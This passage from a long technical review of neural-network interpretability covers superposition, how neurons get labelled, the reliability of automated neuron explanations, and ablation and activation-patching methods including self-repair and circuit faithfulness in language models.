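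These constructions show what a network's weights could compute, but training may not find such weights. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over whether it does. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had mixed an extra linear term into the target, and the advantage vanished when they removed it. On the task without that term, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained on squared error handles half the features and ignores the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more, the network did share neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve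 features. Whether a network computes with shared neurons can therefore depend on the training objective, even with the same task and number of neurons.

### When the best neurons have one meaning

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, proved conditions under which the best possible network has monosemantic neurons. In their model, a set of underlying variables generates the data, and a network learns to predict labels from it. Each neuron ends up encoding exactly one variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, the variables follow a particular sparse and non-negative distribution, activations can't be negative, and there is a cost on large activations. (The proof also fixes the variance within each class.)

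In simulations, all the networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture. Only the combination of sparse data and a ReLU gave one variable per neuron, and this took a long time.

They also describe a case where the code is distributed because the labels depend on the variables only through a smaller number of weighted sums. A network with enough neurons for those sums learns a linear code that mixes the variables together. A sparse decoder can still recover every variable if few are active at once and no two sparse patterns produce the same sums. Sparse autoencoders need these conditions. If the network has too few neurons even for the sums, the best network is generally nonlinear, and x = Σ a_j f_j no longer describes it. In Zhou and Klindt's test, which required eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with fewer than eight neurons and matched them with eight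 or more.

A language model that stores more features than it has neurons fails the exact-match condition, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its neurons to be monosemantic, though it doesn't rule out that some are.

Direct evidence also indicates that the equation is only an approximation. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 without changing their direction, and the network's classification of a cougar photograph changed to cheetah. A direction seems to keep its meaning only within some range of sizes, and an intervention can push activations outside that range. Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work in which days and months lie on circles in two-dimensional spaces, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle.

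### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several things for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. Besides rotated axes and the guessing effect that Bricken and colleagues described, Shi and colleagues report a cause that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity and studied in networks with at least one neuron per feature. Random starting weights can make the same neuron respond more strongly than others to two features, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity then keeps both features on that neuron.

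A neuron may also track one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of wind chill would see a wind-chill neuron respond to both cold and wind, and would probably call it polysemantic. The researcher can fix this with a better label and doesn't need a new set of directions.

### Does memorisation leave anything to find?

After failing to explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, the Google DeepMind team asked whether they should have expected to succeed. In pure memorisation, past examples don't help predict new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers helps little in predicting Donovan Mitchell's team.

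The team distinguishes microfeatures, which pick out one example or a small cluster ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In a pure memorisation task, by definition, no macrofeature other than the answer itself helps to predict the answer, because the model could use such a feature to generalise. Anything the model computes before reaching the answer must therefore be either a macrofeature that is irrelevant to the answer or a mixture of microfeatures that matches no general concept.

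We can always write down such a mixture. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge computes

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

The neuron is a lookup table. The network adds up many such tables, and training finds ones whose sum favours the right answer. This description is exact for any network on a finite list of inputs. In an image classifier, we can often replace a neuron's table with a shorter description, such as "vertical edge on the left", but the team argues that no shorter description exists in pure memorisation.

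Under superposition, neurons are the wrong units to interpret, but better ones exist. Pure memorisation would limit every technique, not just neuron labels, because no choice of directions would turn the intermediate steps into meaningful concepts.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the definition, so its relevance depends on whether real tasks fit that definition. Recalling sports doesn't fully fit it. A probe given only the last token of a name predicts the sport better than chance, and the team accepts that names may carry cultural clues. They call this memorisation with rules of thumb and compare it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. A model could have interpretable features for the rule but none for the exceptions.

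The argument exempts the answer itself, but an answer to one question can be a useful macrofeature for others. "Plays baseball", for example, helps determine which team someone plays for. Such features are exempt because they become available only after the lookup. In Pythia, though, a probe's accuracy rises gradually from layer to layer, and neuron L5N6045 tracks the answer before the last lookup layer has run, so partial answers are interpretable intermediate states. On the other hand, the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly didn't matter for the others, which suggests that the model shares less between facts than it could. The argument is most convincing for the steps between reading a name and the first trace of an answer.

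The argument is also compatible with explanations that don't give every step a meaning. For example, each neuron might be a weak classifier, with the network adding up their outputs. The team objects on practical grounds that when a hypothesis of this kind fails, there are always similar ones to try next. They also suggest explaining a recalled fact by the training data that produced it.

A model could in principle look up facts using separate neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP layer that does this with three neurons per pair and recalls every fact perfectly. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that takes 13,500 neurons, more than a single Pythia layer has. A model also has to store everything else it has learned, which favors a denser encoding.

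*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork* (2024) offers some evidence that memorised answers are different inside the model. It separates prompts that require exact recall from those a model can answer by a heuristic or a guess, and applies causal tracing to each group. This method corrupts the subject's name, restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the original answer returns. For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly at the middle MLP layers on the subject's last token, and the results for the other prompts were fundamentally different. Part of the difference could come from the model being more confident about facts it recalls. The result also concerns where recall happens, so it can't show whether the steps inside those layers have a meaning.

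### What trained models have confirmed

Elhage and colleagues list several observations that agree with their toy models. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to separate many rare meanings of the same token, are extremely polysemantic. These observations support the theory, but less strongly than successful predictions would, because the theory was built to explain polysemantic neurons.

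Shi and colleagues review more specific tests, including one of a toy model's prediction that a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. A fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. That analysis treats tokens as the features and covers only the model's final step, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

Some evidence also links superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause mistakes. In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In later synthetic experiments, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction. For image classifiers trained on real photographs, the evidence so far is a correlation between attacks and interference.

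Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more neurons for the same amount of computation because they run only some of them on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

The closest evidence about MLP neurons in language models comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. In early layers of Pythia models, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. We would expect this if the model stores the compound along a direction that several neurons share. Confirming superposition would require recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons, which the study did not attempt.

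## What neurons fire on across ordinary text

A neuron labelled "baseball" may also respond to features that never appear in prompts about athletes. To find them, researchers have to run ordinary text through the model and look at what makes the neuron fire. The label they give the neuron depends heavily on which text they read.

### How a neuron gets its label

Researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, sort the excerpts by the neuron's highest activation, and read the top ten or twenty. If most of them have something in common, that becomes the neuron's label. This is quick but, as the toy models showed, it can miss whatever causes the neuron's weaker activations.

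*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 16 of its top 20 examples from a search of 10 billion tokens, the neuron fired on the same fragment, the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have concluded that it detects German word fragments.

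A more careful method divides the range of activations into bands and reads excerpts from each. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that, in image models, different bands lead to different explanations of the same neuron. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that slightly moving an activation threshold near the top of the range can replace many of the examples and change what a unit appears to mean. Reading the same number of excerpts from every band shows the variety of things a neuron responds to, but it overrepresents the highest band, which contains very little text. To estimate how often the neuron responds to each thing, researchers have to weight each band by the amount of text in it.

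Researchers can also compute a neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* did this for neurons that had seemed to respond to particular kinds of athletes. Most responded to words about the sport in general, including athletes' names, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada. L5N6045 was also labeled using athletes' names, so its label could be wrong in the same way.

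### Precision, recall and base rates

We can treat a neuron as a detector for the concept in its label. Its precision is the share of its firings that fall on that concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires.

Precision depends on how common the concept is. Take an invented neuron that fires on 80% of baseball tokens and 1% of all other tokens:

| Share of tokens about baseball | Baseball tokens | Other tokens | Firings on baseball | Firings on other text | Precision |
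|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 20 | 98% |
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 999,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The neuron is the same in both rows, with 80% recall in each. A dataset of athletes from three sports resembles the first row, while ordinary text is closer to the second. On ordinary text, more than nine in ten of this neuron's firings would be unrelated to baseball.

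The invented neuron has an AUC of 89.5% in both rows, almost the same as L5N6045's. Nobody has published how often L5N6045 fires on text that isn't about baseball, so its precision on ordinary text is unknown.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that one Pythia neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) But paper titles made up less than half of all the neuron's activations. The rest were section titles, which are so rare that a random sample of other tokens hardly includes any. The broader label "titles" would have described the neuron much better.

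The choice of comparison text can hide other mistakes. Suppose we are looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If we compare politicians' names only with other people's names, we can't tell such a neuron from one that responds to politics in general, and if we compare them with random words, we can't tell it from one that responds to any person.

When precision and recall differ, the gap can help us correct the label. One neuron in Pythia 6.9B fired on all the passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, so "passive verb" was too narrow. Another fired almost only on verbs but skipped passive ones, so "verb" was too broad. Low precision with high recall can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic, and then no simple broadening of the label will help.

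### One unit, several apparent meanings

Changing the text can change the label as well as its precision. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration. BERT is an early language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers call each number a neuron, although these numbers are coordinates of the model's final vector rather than units of an MLP layer.

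The sentences that most activated coordinate 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these datasets alone would have supported a confident label for the coordinate.

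Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single coordinate, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, so finding a pattern in a coordinate's top examples was not evidence that the coordinate was special. Across four datasets, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

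The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be similar, so they share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent it. In another dataset, the same direction leads to a different cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to annotators seeing patterns that aren't there, since some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

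Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of a coordinate and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate in all four datasets. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in a single dataset, and far fewer would show one in all four.

The study casts more doubt on top examples than on MLP neurons, which differ from other directions because they have a nonlinear function. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether individual units are easier to interpret than other directions in AlexNet, an early image classifier. It counted how many different visual concepts matched a unit in one layer, then randomly rotated the layer's axes and counted again. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts, so in that network, at least, the original units were much easier to label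 than arbitrary directions.

### Neurons with a convincing label

Image models provide some of the best examples of neurons that seem to do what their labels suggest. Feucht and Bau describe units in a scene classifier that consistently fire on planes, heads or fur. They also describe a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The neuron's discoverers compared it to cells in the human brain that respond to one celebrity in photographs, drawings and written names. Feucht finds the comparison strained, partly because matching captions forces CLIP to represent such high-level concepts.

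Much of the early evidence for language models came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used sparse probes, classifiers that may use at most *k* neurons. With *k* set to 1, a sparse probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a feature. The researchers searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that appeared to track the kind of text, such as French, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron in Pythia 1B fired on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use it. This evidence is better than a list of top examples because the researchers recorded activations on every token, both inside and outside the target text. It also agrees with the toy models, in which common and important features were the most likely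 to get their own neurons, since the language of a passage matters for nearly every word in it. In the early layers, the probes found the polysemantic compound-word neurons described earlier.

The researchers said it is extremely difficult to prove that even the French neuron has only one meaning. The neuron also fires on French names in English text, which might be an exception or part of how the model represents "French". Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. Any random sample could also miss a very rare second feature, so the researchers suggest looking for one by reading the neuron's top examples in text that should contain hardly any French.

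Probes can also make a feature seem to be in superposition when it isn't. If one neuron predicts "athlete" badly but five together predict it well, the feature might be in superposition, or the five neurons might each respond to a different sport. Checking which neurons fire together separates these cases, since only one sport's neuron should fire for each athlete. Because a sparse probe is designed to use the smallest set of neurons that works, it can leave out others that carry the same information.

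### Explanations written by language models

Nobody can read examples by hand for hundreds of thousands of neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read excerpts along with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activated it. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

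Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The OpenAI researchers also adjusted directions in that layer to make them easier to explain. These averaged 0.718, a large improvement, but the researchers had optimised them for this score.

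*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Because these neurons can have strongly negative activations, the paper describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, has its most positive activations on "east" and "eastern" and its most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

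The system wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each case and kept the one with the highest score. Most candidates were poor. For one neuron, five sample candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best described the neuron as firing on fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". On average, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 and human ones 0.55. This comparison favours the automated descriptions because the system chose them using the same kind of score. The comparison also used 20 top excerpts and only 5 random ones for each neuron. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

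The scores from 2023 and 2024 aren't comparable, because the two projects used different models to predict activations and different mixtures of excerpts. Researchers have since asked what such scores measure.

### Can the scores be trusted?

EleutherAI, a research group, gives an example of a wrong explanation that can score well. Suppose a unit fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the explanation just says "stop". In the top excerpts, the prediction is right every time. The random excerpts rarely contain the word, so the mistake usually goes unnoticed.

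In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring methods for this kind of error. They made correct labels too narrow by deleting half their matches at random, or too broad by adding as many false matches as there were true ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the label matches and the unit fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens).

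Correlation passed only when the researchers sampled inputs evenly. When they used a mixture of top and random inputs, making the label too broad lowered the correlation for just 60% of units. Checking only whether the top examples fit the label never caught a label that was too broad. For example, if a neuron fires on pets, "animal" fits every top example as well as "pet" does.

The failures mostly came from rare concepts, as in the base-rate example. They affect the kind of AUC measured for L5N6045 too, which often hardly changed when Oikarinen and colleagues made a label too narrow. On ordinary text, "baseball" could get a high AUC even if the neuron responded just as strongly to cricket, because cricket would be a tiny part of the comparison text. (Their paper swaps the usual names for precision and recall, since it treats the label as predicting the neuron.)

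These results help explain why Huang and colleagues found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident explanations. They also suggest scoring explanations on evenly sampled text, but this needs many more labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the labeling cost about 30-fold by choosing inputs for human raters according to how much each is likely to affect the estimate.

The most recent check, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), uses 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. Chen compared these predictions with a rule that ignores the explanation and the text, and predicts high activation throughout the first five excerpts in each file. Because OpenAI's files list the top excerpts first, the rule averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 was never shown that order, so it couldn't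 have used the same shortcut. But a method can evidently reach such a score by identifying which excerpts activate the neuron, without identifying which words do.

The explanations still contain some information. Jev, a newer commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, averaged 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them between neurons. The latest scores for these neurons are about 0.16 to 0.20. Newer systems may do better, because the explanations date from 2023 and Chen didn't test a current closed language model as the predictor.

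Other scoring methods have similar problems. In fuzzing, a language model sees text with certain tokens marked and judges whether they fit an explanation. On stored tests of units learned by sparse autoencoders, Chen got 96.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching examples) just by counting the marks, knowing how many the non-matching examples had. The language models got 83.8%. But when Chen re-ran one of the original models without this clue, its score barely changed, so that model apparently hadn't relied on it. Chen also doesn't show that published rankings of units are wrong.

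Better scoring won't help if no short explanation can describe the neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises earlier systems for forcing a single description on each neuron, which produces vague generalisations when the neuron responds to several things.

### Do people find other directions easier to understand?

Two studies of image classifiers used human participants. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants and compared neurons with learned directions in ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

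The researchers learned the directions by matrix factorisation, which rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

Participants could sometimes answer by elimination, for example by noticing that all the contrasting images showed monkeys. Using contrasting images from similar categories reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In ResNet50, participants were then right 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for neurons. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. The learned directions influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so they weren't easier to understand merely because they were unimportant.

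The advantage is real but moderate, and people did far better than chance with neurons too. The study took its examples from each unit's top 150 images, so it measured how coherent the strongest activations look. A unit could do well while responding to something quite different at lower activations.

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components were significantly easier for people to interpret and captured more of what the network does. This is compatible with the earlier finding that random rotations made AlexNet harder to label, because its neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions but harder than well-chosen ones. Principal components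 are at right angles to each other and can't outnumber the neurons, so this improvement comes from rotating the axes and isn't evidence of superposition.

Neither study involved a language model. Colin and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison on text, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, relied on one author's ratings of 162 units, though that author saw examples from the whole activation range.

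### Firing without a known use

Even a label that passed all of these tests, with high precision and recall on evenly sampled text, would describe only which inputs go with high activations.

OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. It would fire on exactly the same tokens in both cases, so looking at more text wouldn't show which one it does. Researchers would have to change the neuron's activation and see how the model's predictions change.

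## What switching units off and patching them can show

Researchers can't simply delete a neuron from a running model, because its activation always has some value. They have to replace that value with another, and their choice determines what the experiment removes.

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. This is simple, but the neuron may rarely be at zero on real text. If its activation is usually near 5, later layers may rely on that value as a fixed offset, and zeroing it will disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the concept under study.

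Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They averaged activations over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the replacement values kept the information that a name comes next but not which name.

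Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on one other input. The result depends on which input the researcher picks, but the replacement is at least a value the neuron actually takes.

### Activation patching and its formula

Activation patching also copies an activation from one run into another, usually between two prompts that differ in a single respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

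1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one part of the model its saved activation from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, the patched part carries information that matters for the answer. To measure how far the answer moves, researchers often use the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference (LD) here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

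effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The normalized effect of a patch is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. For example, if the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 0 after patching, the effect is 4/8, or 0.5.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the model needs a part rather than whether that part is enough to produce the answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two neurons each carry enough information to produce "Paris". Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting either one in the clean run doesn't change it, because the other still works.

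### Faithful and complete circuits

A circuit is a set of parts, with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still performs the task. The closer the result is to the full model's, the more faithful the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score as

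faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the IOI task. The full model preferred the right name by 3.56 logits on average, and the circuit alone reached 87% of that. (They divided by the full model's score without subtracting a baseline.)

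A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms for a task, either one alone is faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for completeness. They remove the same subset K from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Here F is the average logit difference and M is the full model. There are too many subsets K to try them all. The circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the full model's score. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour but isn't a complete account of it.

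### Why researchers use gradient estimates

Finding a circuit by intervention alone requires rerunning the model for every connection on every prompt. Rai and colleagues put the number of connections between attention heads and MLP layers at about 10,000 in GPT-2 small and a million in Llama 3.1 8B. There would be far more connections between individual neurons.

Gradients offer a shortcut. If an ablation would change an activation from a to a′, the metric changes by roughly

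(a′ − a) × (slope of the metric with respect to a)

One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation. Estimating a patch's effect from this slope assumes that the output changes linearly between the original and patched values, so the estimate can be badly wrong where the response curves. Integrated gradients, a more reliable version, averages the slope at several points between the two values.

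At a coarse scale, the estimates can be very accurate. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The two methods ranked windows of ten layers very similarly in two models, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.98. These correlations don't measure how accurate the estimates are for single neurons, so it is safer to use the estimates to shortlist neurons and then run the real interventions on those.

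### The replacement value and the metric change the answer

Causal tracing originally corrupted the subject of a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another real name, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise produced a clear peak at the middle MLP layers, which suggested that the model recalls facts there. The peak was only a half to a fifth as high when they swapped names instead.

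They suspect that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. In the IOI task, the heads that copy the answer normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the names preserved the normal pattern. But noise doesn't always exaggerate, since swapping tokens produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

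Patching can miss a component because of the metric used. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, so a head like these had to lower the probability of the right name by more than 0.027. But the corrupted prompts had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by only 0.022 and went undetected, although it was easy to detect using the logit difference.

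The same circuit can also get very different faithfulness scores depending on how they are measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Varying these choices moved the IOI circuit's score from its original 87% to below 0% in some cases and above 100% in others. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave substantially higher scores than taking the percentage of the averages.

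Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to compute the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection appears irrelevant. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of this circuit, but all of them recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search.

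Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on one scale. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

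A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value for "false". On the false statement, the dose is +2, so switching the neuron off strengthens the signal this was supposed to remove. Zero may also be lower than L5N6045's usual value for athletes who don't play baseball, which could explain why zeroing that neuron did more damage than setting it to its average.

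### Later layers can make up for a missing part

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had mostly not been copying the name began to do so, an effect researchers call self-repair.

To measure it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, first calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the right token. They then ablate the head and compare:

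self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, including in a million-token test of Pythia 1B. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head, so we can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a constant.

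Part of the self-repair comes from how the model scales the residual stream before computing logits. The model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

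Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is this kind of opposition, already present before anyone intervenes. They found that responses changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, whereas the contribution of a neuron that only switched on to repair damage should stay flat and then jump. In four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those worked against the original signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well.

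This makes self-repair look more predictable than Rushing and Nanda expected. But the main experiments covered one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten information-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and measures what compensates for them. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLP layers, not counting heads known to suppress copying. Crudely rounding the model's weights produced the same kind of compensation, so it isn't limited to ablation.

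Because of self-repair, an ablation measures how well the model performs without a part, which can be quite different from how much the part normally contributes. Some of the probability that Pythia still assigns to "baseball" without L5N6045 could come from later layers compensating. Rushing and Nanda point out that this matters less for finding circuits, because the researcher only has to decide whether each part is important, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Researchers can still misclassify borderline parts.

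### An average can combine opposite effects

Suppose ablating a unit lowers the logit difference by 2 on 60% of prompts and raises it by 1 on the other 40%. The average fall is 0.8, so a report that gives only the average will describe the unit as helping with the task.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In one, a latent from a sparse autoencoder seemed important for the IOI task as a whole but was involved only when the repeated name came first in the sentence. In the other, steering a model towards an opinion had a smoothly increasing effect on average but pushed a significant fraction of examples away from it.

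A circuit's average faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's performance, can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the faithfulness scores for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit could span 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where it outperforms the model offset prompts where it does worse.

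Rai and colleagues tested whether different versions of one task use the same circuit. They varied details such as the number of people in a sentence or whether the verb was passive, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In only 43 pairs did each version's circuit also work on the other version's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

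A circuit can score well even if it mixes separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using both addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks need different mechanisms, and the search had combined parts of both.

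Reporting the spread of effects as well as the average would expose many of these cases. Finding the subgroups is harder. Rai and colleagues sorted prompts into groups by their gradient estimates. This separated the versions well when neither version's circuit transferred to the other. In less extreme cases, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

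### Small effects, and what accuracy misses

Under superposition, switching off a single neuron has a small effect even without self-repair, because each neuron carries only part of a feature. Patching a single neuron has a small effect for the same reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as patching along the neuron's axis.

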